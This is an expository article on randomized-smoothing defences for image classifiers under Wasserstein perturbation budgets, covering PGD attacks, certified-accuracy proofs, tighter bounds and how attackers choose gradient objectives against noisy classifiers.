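# Attacks on randomized-smoothing defences under Wasserstein perturbation budgets

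## What is being attacked, and what does a Wasserstein budget limit?

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker who slightly alters the picture before the network receives it can often make the network return a wrong class. Randomized smoothing defends against this by adding random noise to the picture. Because the defender knows the exact distribution of the noise, they can prove a limit on the harm that any sufficiently small alteration can do.

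Calling a change "sufficiently small" requires a way to measure its size. Most work on smoothing sets the same maximum change for every picture. A limit based on Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible, can instead cap the average change over a whole dataset or the movement of brightness within a single picture. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for a limit on the average change and then attacks its own defence within that limit.

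### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a picture x and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign x + r to that class. They measured the size of r by its ℓ2 norm, ‖r‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For every network and picture they tried, they found such a change that people could hardly see.

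These changes do more damage than ordinary noise because their direction matters far more than their size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and the network still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class y. An attacker who knows the network's weights (a "white-box" attacker) can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇L, which gives the direction in pixel space in which the loss increases fastest. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the change with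 the highest loss within a fixed set of allowed changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search. Suppose the allowed changes δ are those with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ e, a ball of radius e around the original picture. The attacker starts at δ = 0, or at a random point in the ball, and repeats two operations:

1. Step: δ ← δ + τ · ∇L(x + δ, y) / ‖∇L(x + δ, y)‖₂
2. Projection: δ ← δ · min(1, e / ‖δ‖₂)

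Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step exactly τ long, where τ is the step size. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* that the steps are typically too small without this division. The projection replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it, which for an ℓ2 ball only means shrinking δ. With e = 1 and a two-pixel picture, a step that ends at δ = (0.66, 0.88) has length 1.1, and the projection shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8).

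Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, under a cap on the change to any single pixel, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. Still, surviving PGD shows only that PGD failed, and many defences that looked sound against the attacks of their day later fell to stronger ones. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proved limit on the harm any attack within a stated budget can do.

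### Smoothing with Gaussian noise

The standard form of smoothing comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be the base classifier, an ordinary network. The noise ε follows the distribution N(0, σ²I): every pixel value receives its own independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy of x:

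g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

The defender normally trains f on noisy pictures, because a network that has seen only clean ones may handle noisy ones badly.

Let p be the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and suppose p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every altered picture within ℓ2 distance

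R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve's area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. To give a sense of scale, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.0 could take one pixel across its full range or move a hundred pixels by a tenth of the range each. Raising p to 0.99 lifts the radius to about 1.16, while at p just above one half it is almost nothing.

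The proof turns on a worst case. Shifting the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Suppose all anyone knows about f is that it returns the winning class with probability p at x. Among all the classifiers that fit this description, the one that suffers most from the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the shift it returns the old class with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

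This falls to one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Since such a classifier could exist, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. Earlier guarantees based on differential privacy and Rényi divergence were valid but loose, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026). Cohen and colleagues gave the first provably optimal one. The formula also does not depend on the architecture of f. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still presents this "black-box" property as the reason smoothing works on any classifier without modification.

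The certified radius R is a worst-case bound, so a real network may well keep its prediction under perturbations larger than R. Only an attack can show how large a perturbation actually changes it.

### A majority of votes, or a single draw

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Under majority-vote smoothing, the defender runs many noisy copies of the picture through f and returns the most frequent class, or abstains if its lead is too small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Certifying a radius takes far more copies than predicting a class. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per picture, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026)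 still gives tens of thousands as typical.

With that many votes the answer is nearly fixed: if p = 0.9 and a hundred copies vote, the most likely class practically always wins. Even with few votes, the classifier behaves much like a fixed function under attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that with roughly five or more copies, accuracy under PGD was about the same for fresh noise as for frozen noise. The protection there seems to come from pooling predictions on several noisy copies of the picture, and the attacker's uncertainty about the noise adds little.

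In single-draw smoothing, the defender adds noise once, runs f once and returns the result without a vote, so the same picture can get different answers on different runs. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) analysed classifiers of this kind in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. The natural loss for one picture is the probability of misclassifying it, which the attacker tries to raise. Kumar and colleagues use the same defence, and their certificate bounds the classifier's accuracy over the whole dataset but does not guarantee any individual prediction.

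An attack on majority-vote smoothing succeeds only if it changes which class wins the vote, whereas an attack on single-draw smoothing raises the probability of error, with no threshold at which it starts to succeed. Take the picture with p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5 again, and assume the worst-case base classifier. A change of length 0.51 in the worst direction lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to about 0.6. The correct class still wins the majority vote, because 0.51 is inside the certified radius of 0.64, but the single-draw error rate rises from 10% to about 40%. Now take a picture whose probability of a correct answer is 0.51, and suppose a tiny change lowers it to 0.49. With enough copies and only two classes in play, the majority flips, while the single-draw error rate rises by two percentage points.

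### Wasserstein distance

Let P and Q be two ways of spreading one unit of mass over the same points. A transport plan is a table Π whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the mass moved from point i to point j. Its row sums must equal P and its column sums must equal Q. The cost of a plan is the sum of Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from i to j. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q), also known as the earth mover's distance, is the lowest cost of any plan when Cᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j.

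For example, put three points on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. Let P place masses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on them, and let Q place 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. This is one of the cheapest plans:

| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | Mass in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **1** | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Mass in Q** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The plan moves a mass of 0.2 one unit and another 0.2 two units, so its total mass times distance is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Mass that stays in place adds nothing. No plan can have a lower total, because 0.4 of the mass has to cross the gap between positions 0 and 1, and 0.2 has to cross the gap between 1 and 2. Splitting each point's mass among the three destinations in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 also produces Q, but with a total of 0.9.

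The same arithmetic applies whether the points are pictures or pixels. They could be three pictures of the same class, one ℓ2 unit apart, with masses giving how often each occurs in the data, which leads to a dataset budget. They could also be three pixels in a row, with masses giving their brightness, which leads to an image budget. The two budgets restrict an attacker in quite different ways.

### When the mass is the dataset

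Under a dataset budget, each of n test pictures carries mass 1/n, and the transport cost of changing a picture is the ℓ2 distance between its old and new versions. Kumar and colleagues also set the cost of moving mass between labels to infinity, so the attacker can alter a picture of a cat but not its label.

Any attack is itself a transport plan, since it sends each clean picture x to an altered picture Adv(x). That plan costs exactly the average size of the change. W₁ is the cost of the cheapest plan, so it can only be equal or lower:

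W₁(clean data, attacked data) ≤ average of ‖Adv(x) − x‖₂

W₁ is at most the average perturbation size, so an attacker who keeps that average below the budget has met the budget. W₁ can be much smaller than the average. If an attack turned two cat pictures into each other, both pictures would change a lot, but the dataset would stay the same and W₁ would be zero.

An attacker can cause more errors when a limit applies to the average change across pictures than when the same limit applies to each picture. For example, an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier might already misclassify the first of four pictures, while the other three need changes of length 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0 before it errs. Under a fixed limit of 0.5 per picture, the attacker can flip only the second, and accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Under an average budget of 0.5, the attacker can divide a total change of 2.0 among the four pictures.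 Flipping the second and third uses 1.3, and accuracy falls to 25%. The attacker leaves the first picture unchanged because it is already misclassified, and the fourth because flipping it would exceed the total.

The remaining 0.7 would be enough to move 23% of the fourth picture's mass the full distance of 3.0, which amounts to altering that picture 23% of the times it comes up. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes an attack that divides each data point's mass among candidate versions in this way.

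The example is less clear-cut under single-draw smoothing, because no perturbation length then guarantees that a picture will be misclassified. But the attacker still has a reason to divide the budget unevenly, since each unit of change adds more error for some pictures than for others.

A fixed limit per picture is also a Wasserstein budget, the p = ∞ case of the general distance Wₚ used in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Here p is an exponent, not the probability from the smoothing formula. Each plan is scored by averaging the p-th power of the distances travelled and taking the p-th root, and Wₚ is the smallest score over all plans. A larger p penalises long distances more heavily. At p = ∞, only the longest distance that any mass travels counts, so W∞ ≤ 0.5 means that no picture moves by more than 0.5.

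In the four-picture attack, the changes were 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0. If the pictures are far enough apart that the optimal transport plan matches each to its own altered version, W₁ is 0.325, W₂ is about 0.49 and W∞ is 0.9. A budget of 0.5 therefore permits the attack under W₁ and W₂ but not under W∞. Any attack permitted under W∞ is also permitted under W₁ and W₂ at the same budget, because an average never exceeds the maximum. As Bai and colleagues note, this makes an attacker with a finite p strictly stronger than one with a fixed limit of the same size on each picture. An attack at "budget 0.5" in one paper and a certificate at "radius 0.5" in another may refer to different limits, so a reader needs to check which limit each paper uses before comparing them.

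### When the mass is brightness

Under an image budget, the mass is the pixel brightness within a single image. Wong and colleagues, who introduced this limit for attacks, scale the pixel values to add up to one, then measure how much brightness the attacker moves between pixels and how far. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel or, if moving it twice as far uses twice as much of the budget, 1% of it by ten pixels. The attacker cannot add brightness to the image.

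Wasserstein distance ranks changes to an image very differently from a limit on pixel values. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of six pixels. Shifting its content one pixel to the right changes the pixel values as much as possible, but it uses little of the Wasserstein budget because each bit of brightness moves only one pixel. Making all the pixels a little greyer hardly changes any one value, but it uses a lot of the budget because brightness on the left has to travel halfway across the picture.

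The Wasserstein distance between two images also depends on how distance between pixels is measured. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) counts horizontal plus vertical steps, so a diagonal neighbour is 2 away. The attack of Wong and colleagues uses straight-line distance, so the same neighbour is about 1.41 away. The two conventions never differ by more than a factor of √2, and Levine and Feizi rescale their certificates by that factor before comparing them with the attack. Their defence is also new in adding noise to flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels instead of to the pixel values.

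An image budget applies to each image separately. Budget left unused on one image can't be used on another, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which images to attack. The difficulty is instead in the projection step of projected gradient descent (PGD). Projecting onto an ℓ2 ball takes one multiplication, but for a Wasserstein ball, even checking whether a point lies inside requires solving an optimal transport problem.

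## How much accuracy can any attack take away within a dataset budget?

An attacker who stays within a dataset budget of ε can lower the accuracy of a single-draw classifier with Gaussian noise by at most

ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

From here on, ε stands for the budget, not the noise. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the limit is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.197. A classifier that gets 70% of clean pictures right therefore gets at least 50.3% right under any attack within that budget.

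Kumar and colleagues prove this limit in Theorem 1 of their paper. They write ψ(ε) as erf(ε/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. For small budgets ψ(ε) is close to 0.4ε/σ, so doubling the noise roughly halves the possible loss. But the guaranteed accuracy is clean accuracy minus ψ(ε), and more noise usually lowers clean accuracy.

### Proof of the theorem

Let s(x, y) be the probability that the single-draw classifier returns the true label y for picture x. Accuracy is the average of s over the data. The theorem states that if W₁(clean data, attacked data) ≤ ε, then

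|clean accuracy − attacked accuracy| ≤ ψ(ε)

This covers every attack whose average perturbation size is at most ε, since W₁ never exceeds that average.

The proof first pairs clean pictures with attacked ones. Since W₁ is at most ε, some transport plan turns the clean data into the attacked data while moving pictures an average distance of at most ε. The two pictures in a pair (x₁, x₂) drawn from this plan have the same label y, because moving any share of the mass between labels would make the average distance infinite. On its own, x₁ follows the clean distribution and x₂ the attacked one, so the average of s(x₁, y) − s(x₂, y) over all pairs equals the loss of accuracy.

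Now take a single pair. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the probability densities of the noisy copies of x₁ and x₂, and let g(z) be 1 if the base classifier labels the noisy picture z correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

s(x₁, y) − s(x₂, y) = ∫ g(z) (μ₁(z) − μ₂(z)) dz

This difference is largest when g is 1 wherever μ₁ exceeds μ₂ and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. No base classifier can therefore lose more accuracy on this pair than that distance.

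With Gaussian noise, μ₁ and μ₂ are Gaussian distributions of the same shape whose centres are a distance e apart. The density of μ₁ is higher than that of μ₂ on x₁'s side of the plane halfway between the centres. A noisy copy of x₁ lands on that side with probability Φ(e/(2σ)), and a noisy copy of x₂ does so with probability 1 − Φ(e/(2σ)). The total variation distance is the difference between these probabilities, 2Φ(e/(2σ)) − 1, which is ψ(e).

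It remains to average over pairs. The function ψ is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as e grows. Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function, the average of the values is never more than the value at the average:

loss of accuracy ≤ average of ψ(e) ≤ ψ(average of e) ≤ ψ(ε)

In the four-picture example, the changes are 0, 0.4, 0.9 and 0. With σ = 0.5, the values of ψ are 0, 0.311, 0.632 and 0, which average 0.236. The average change is 0.325, and ψ(0.325) is 0.255, which is larger. The limit uses this larger value, so it holds however the attacker divides the budget among pictures.

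Pinot and colleagues had already derived the same formula for an attacker with a fixed limit on every picture. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, they report classifiers with clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% when no change is longer than 0.5. Jensen's inequality extends a guarantee of this form to an average budget without weakening it, so accuracy of at least clean accuracy minus ψ(0.5) is guaranteed whether 0.5 is the limit on every picture or the average across the dataset.

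### Other noise and other data

The proof uses Gaussian noise only in the formula for ψ. It works with any increasing concave function that bounds the total variation distance between the noise distributions around two inputs in terms of the distance between the inputs. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, point out that such a function always exists. One example is the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the plot of total variation distance against the distance between inputs.

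For noise spread uniformly over an interval of width b in each coordinate, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, ψ(ε) is ε/b, up to a maximum of 1. In an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues study shifts of hue using noise that stays the same when every hue rotates by the same angle. A shifted picture and the original then have identical noise distributions, so the certified accuracy doesn't fall as the budget grows.

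The theorem treats each input separately, so it does not apply to a model that uses several recent inputs for each prediction, such as a speech detector. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi prove that a model with a window of w inputs loses at most wψ(ε) in accuracy, however long the stream is. The factor w appears because each altered input can affect w predictions. With σ = 0.5, ε = 0.25 and a window of two, the limit doubles from 0.197 to 0.395.

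### From the theorem to a certificate

The theorem subtracts ψ(ε) from the true clean accuracy, which a defender can only estimate. The simplest way is to draw test pictures independently, add noise once to each and count the correct answers. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

Kumar and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method to compute a lower bound on clean accuracy from the number of correctly classified pictures. The bound is the accuracy at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α, usually 0.001. At any lower accuracy, a count that high would be even less likely. If the classifier gets 7,000 of 10,000 pictures right, the lower bound is about 68.6%, and subtracting ψ(0.25) leaves a certified accuracy of 48.8%. The attacker's budget lowers the certified accuracy by 19.7 percentage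 points. Uncertainty about clean accuracy lowers it by only 1.4 points, and testing more pictures would reduce only this smaller loss.

For their certificates against changes in colour and brightness, Kumar and colleagues use 100,000 samples for the entire distribution, which takes about 25 seconds on one graphics card. Cohen and colleagues used that many for each picture. Kumar and colleagues need fewer because their certificate concerns only overall accuracy, so the defender never has to estimate any one picture's success probability precisely.

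### The worst case for one picture

The function ψ depends on how far a picture moves, but not on how reliably the classifier handled it beforehand. Let p be the probability that the single-draw classifier gets the clean picture right, and suppose the attacker moves the picture by e. The base classifier that loses the most accuracy is the one with a flat boundary from Cohen and colleagues' proof.

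We can divide the space of noisy pictures into small regions. Each region has a clean probability, under the noise around the clean picture, and an altered probability, under the noise around the altered picture. The clean probabilities of the regions where the base classifier is correct must add up to p. The worst classifier is correct in the regions where the altered probability is smallest relative to the clean one, because this gives it the lowest probability of being correct after the attack.

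This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restates the lemma for smoothing and extends it to attackers who alter text and an image together. The paper shows that checking the two parts separately and combining the results isn't valid, because the worst joint classifier generally doesn't split into separate rules for text and images.

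For Gaussian noise the calculation is short. Let t measure position along the direction of attack, with the clean picture at t = 0 and the altered one at t = e. The ratio of altered to clean density is

exp((et − e²/2)/σ²)

This ratio rises with t, so the worst classifier is correct for all t up to some cutoff c. Its clean success probability is Φ(c/σ). Setting that equal to p gives c = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the attack the noise is centred at e, and the success probability falls to

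Φ((c − e)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ)

For Cohen and colleagues' certified radius, only the point where this expression reaches one half matters. Under single-draw smoothing the whole curve does.

With p = 0.9 and e = σ = 0.5, the success probability can fall to 0.611, a loss of 0.289. The general limit on the loss, ψ(0.5), is 0.383, about a third higher.

### When an attack reaches the limit

The loss for one picture is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ). This is the area under the standard bell curve over an interval of width e/σ that ends at Φ⁻¹(p). The area is largest when the interval is centred on the peak of the curve, which happens when p = Φ(e/(2σ)). The loss then equals ψ(e). For e = σ = 0.5:

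| Clean success probability | Lowest possible after the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.908 | 0.082 |
| 0.90 | 0.611 | 0.289 |
| 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.383 |
| 0.50 | 0.159 | 0.341 |
| 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

An attacker must first use up the margin on pictures the classifier almost always gets right, and can take little accuracy from those the classifier usually gets wrong.

It's easy to build an entire dataset on which an attack reaches ψ(ε). The base classifier splits the space with a flat boundary, and every clean picture lies on the correct side, ε/2 from the boundary. The attacker moves each picture by ε straight across the boundary, to a distance of ε/2 on the wrong side. Accuracy falls from Φ(ε/(2σ)) to 1 − Φ(ε/(2σ)), a loss of exactly ψ(ε). With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, accuracy falls from 59.9% to 40.1%.

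So nobody can prove a smaller limit from σ and ε alone. But this classifier was right only 59.9% of the time before any attack, and a defender with a more accurate classifier has information that Theorem 1 doesn't use.

### Tighter limits when clean accuracy is high

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use that information for an attacker with a fixed perturbation limit on each input. They study conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They add noise once to each input, as in single-draw smoothing, and the probability that the set contains the true label takes the place of accuracy.

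They prove that the worst case Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where r is the fixed limit, is a convex function of p. For a convex function Jensen's inequality runs the other way, so the average of the worst cases is at least the worst case at the average. If A is the average clean success probability, then the average under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) − r/σ)

With A = 0.9 and r = σ = 0.5, this guarantees 61.1% accuracy, while subtracting ψ(0.5) from 90% gives only 51.7%. Differences in success probability between inputs can only help the defender here. If half the inputs have a success probability of 1 and half have 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but accuracy can't fall below 71.9%.

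The defender chooses the success rate they want under attack, then works out the rate they need without an attack. To guarantee 90% against changes of up to 0.25 with σ = 0.5, they calibrate the model to include the true label 96.3% of the time on clean inputs, which makes the sets of labels larger. Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over the noise, and that an attacker could break it if the noise were fixed. Theorem 1 also assumes that the attacker has to choose the altered picture without knowing which noise the defender will draw.

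The tighter formula does not apply to an average budget. Suppose σ = 0.5, every picture has a success probability of 0.99, and the base classifier is the worst possible one. With a fixed limit of 0.5 per picture, the attacker can reduce accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. With an average budget of 0.5, the attacker can instead change only 30% of the pictures, by 1.67 each. The success probability of those pictures falls to about 0.16, and overall accuracy drops by 25 points.

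No other way of dividing the budget reduces accuracy on this dataset noticeably more. The worst-case drop is therefore about three times what the fixed-limit formula gives, but still well below the 38.3-point bound in Theorem 1. For a very accurate classifier, a guarantee based on both clean accuracy and an average budget could be tighter than that bound.

### What an average can hide

A limit on the average loss still allows the loss to be concentrated on a few pictures. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and the budget is 0.25. An attacker who uses the whole budget on one class can change each of its pictures by 2.5. With σ = 0.5, ψ(2.5) is 0.988, so the theorem gives that class almost no protection. Even if the class lost all of its accuracy, overall accuracy would fall by at most 10 percentage points, about half of what the theorem permits.

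Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal, because it holds on average over inputs but not for any particular input or group. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by Zargarbashi and colleagues, develops another marginal guarantee. It replaces the usual certificate with a check that needs only one pass through the network, and limits how often the check approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. The attacker again has a fixed perturbation limit for each input.

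On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and changes of up to 0.14, the check approved 56.1% of pictures with a false-approval rate of 2.3%, within the allowed 5%. The standard certificate approved 70.1%, using 1,950 passes per picture. The check's errors were uneven across classes. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.12, 12% of approvals were false for cats and for deer. The authors suggest calibrating the check separately for each class, which requires more calibration data.

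### Guarantees that depend on the network

Earlier guarantees for Wasserstein shifts relied on properties of the network. Suppose a network's probability of being correct changes by at most L, a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of distance that a picture moves. Matching clean pictures with attacked ones, as in the proof above, then shows that accuracy falls by at most Lε, but a useful L is hard to find.

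Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, measured how severe this problem is for ResNet-110, the architecture that Kumar and colleagues use on CIFAR-10. For a version trained with noise of σ = 0.5, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound of 9.7 billion. Searching for the steepest change near real images gives an estimate of only 19, but this is not a proven bound because the search can miss steeper places. Even a proven constant of 19 would be too large to help, since it would let a probability fall from 1 to 0 over a distance of about 0.05.

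Smoothing gives a small Lipschitz constant without inspecting the network. ψ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The success probability of a single-draw classifier can't change faster than that, whatever base classifier the defender uses.

Knowing more about the network can still tighten a smoothing guarantee. The worst-case classifier switches abruptly from right to wrong at its boundary, and a network whose output changes gradually cannot do that. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues prove a larger certified radius for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Their experiments have to use local estimates of the constant, so they present the resulting radii as approximations, not certificates.

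Another approach puts a price on moving the data. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, bound the average loss, in the sense of the quantity that training minimises, over all attacked distributions within a Wasserstein budget ρ. For any price λ > 0, they prove that

worst average loss ≤ λρ + average over clean x₀ of maxₓ E[loss(x + z) − λ‖x + z − x₀‖₂²]

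where z is the smoothing noise and E is the average over it. The maximum is a surrogate loss: the attacker gains whatever loss they cause but pays λ for each unit of squared distance. The defender can train the network to minimise this surrogate. Smoothing makes the loss change gradually enough that, when the price is high, the quantity to maximise has a single peak that gradient steps can find. A high price corresponds to a small budget.

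This result is hard to compare with Theorem 1 because it bounds the loss rather than the accuracy, uses squared distance as the transport cost, and counts the defender's own noise as part of the shift. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an average squared length of 768, while an attack of length 0.25 has a squared length of 0.0625. Theorem 1 leaves the noise out of the budget, and its limit on accuracy is the same for every network.

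## How does an attacker find a direction when the classifier's answer is random?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves a picture in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Against a smoothed classifier, the attacker wants to raise the probability of an error over the noise. The attacker can estimate that probability by running noisy copies of the picture through the base classifier and counting the wrong answers, but the count doesn't show which way to move the picture. Suppose the base classifier gets 10 of 100 copies wrong. If the attacker brightens one pixel by a millionth in every copy, almost certainly no answer changes and the count stays at 10. The count changes only in jumps, when a copy crosses a boundary between classes, so its gradient with respect to the picture is zero wherever it exists.

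The true probability changes smoothly as the picture changes because it averages over every possible noise draw, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) describes the same obstacle for defenders who want to train a smoothed classifier directly. The exact smoothed classifier is intractable, and the sampled version is not differentiable.

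### Softmax outputs in place of votes

The last layer of a classification network gives every class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the largest number. Let F_y(u) be the softmax output for the true class y on a noisy picture u. It changes gradually with u, so attackers average it over the smoothing noise, here written z, instead of counting votes:

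G_y(x) = average over z of F_y(x + z)

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues call this the soft smoothed classifier, and they call the one based on votes the hard smoothed classifier. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attack the soft version and report that the resulting pictures also fool the hard one.

The average softmax output and the share of correct answers can still change by very different amounts. If a change lowers the true class's output from 0.95 to 0.60 on every draw, the average falls by 0.35 but no answer changes. In a two-class problem, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 on every draw makes every answer wrong but lowers the average by only 0.02. Jeong and Shin make a related objection to the softmax average as a training target: it rewards high confidence as well as consistent answers under noise, and a smoothed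 classifier needs only the consistency. Their training method produces networks with lower but steadier confidence.

Salman and colleagues show that multiplying all the scores by a constant β before applying softmax makes the average approach the vote share as β grows without limit, but they expect a larger β to make the attack harder to optimise. A large β can make optimisation harder because some draws then have almost no influence on the gradient. For example, if there are two classes and the correct score leads by 2 on one draw, the output falls by about 0.1 per unit of lead lost when β = 1, but by only about 0.00000002 when β = 10. Salman and colleagues use β = 1, the ordinary softmax, and leave open whether another value would give a stronger attack.

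### Before or after the logarithm

The usual loss for one picture is −log F_y, known as the cross-entropy. An attacker can average the outputs and then take the logarithm, or take the logarithm for each draw and then average. With δ for the attacker's change to the picture, the two objectives are:

- loss of the average: −log(average over z of F_y(x + δ + z))
- average of the losses: average over z of −log F_y(x + δ + z)

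Salman and colleagues maximise the loss of the average prediction under noise, whereas Cohen and colleagues, attacking their own defence, had maximised the average of the losses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this was not really the quantity of interest, because fooling a majority vote requires making some wrong class at least as probable as the right one. Salman and colleagues add that maximising the average of the losses leads to an adversarial example for the base classifier that survives noise, when the attack should target the smoothed classifier itself.

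For single-draw smoothing, Kumar and colleagues went back to averaging the losses. They reason that each draw should have its own loss because this defence never averages outputs.

That argument is not decisive, because the loss of the average also suits single-draw smoothing. The attacker of a single-draw classifier wants to lower the probability of a correct answer, and the direct softmax surrogate for that probability is the average of F_y. Lowering this average is equivalent to raising the loss of the average, because the logarithm is monotonic.

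The average of the losses has a looser connection to the error rate. When the network misclassifies a draw, F_y is at most one half, so the loss on that draw is at least log 2, about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. This bound helps a defender, who can limit the error rate by lowering the average loss, but an attacker can raise the average loss without causing more errors. For example, lowering F_y from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a draw that is already wrong adds 4.6 to its loss and no errors, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 on another draw adds only 0.4 and can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

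### How the objectives weight the draws

Take m noise draws and write qᵢ for the true class's output on draw i. The gradient of the average of the losses is

(1/m) · Σ ∇(−log qᵢ)

so every draw's log-loss gradient has the same weight, 1/m. For the loss of the average, the chain rule gives −Σ∇qᵢ / Σqⱼ. Since ∇qᵢ = −qᵢ∇(−log qᵢ), this equals

Σ wᵢ · ∇(−log qᵢ), where wᵢ = qᵢ / Σqⱼ

Noise draws on which the network still gives the true class a high probability now get more weight, and draws that it already misclassifies get little.

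The log-loss gradients also differ in length. With two classes, let the lead be the true class's score minus the other score. The gradient of −log q is then −(1 − q) times the gradient of the lead. The average of the losses therefore weights each draw's lead gradient by 1 − q, which is largest for the draws that are most wrong. Up to a common factor, the loss of the average weights it by q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5, where a small perturbation can change the answer.

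Suppose an attacker uses two draws in a two-class problem. The true class has q = 0.60 on draw A, so the network is still right, and q = 0.05 on draw B, so the network is already wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each unit of darkening at one pixel lowers the lead on A by one, and each unit at another pixel lowers the lead on B by one.

The log-loss gradient is 0.40 along A's pixel and 0.95 along B's. The average of the losses gives each half weight, for a direction of (0.20, 0.475), or (0.39, 0.92) after scaling to length one. The loss of the average uses weights of 0.92 and 0.08, for a direction of (0.37, 0.07), or (0.98, 0.19) after scaling. A step of length 0.5 then has these effects:

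| | Before | After a step on the loss of the average | After a step on the average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| q on draw A | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| q on draw B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average output | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Average loss | 1.75 | 1.91 | 2.02 |
| Wrong answers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

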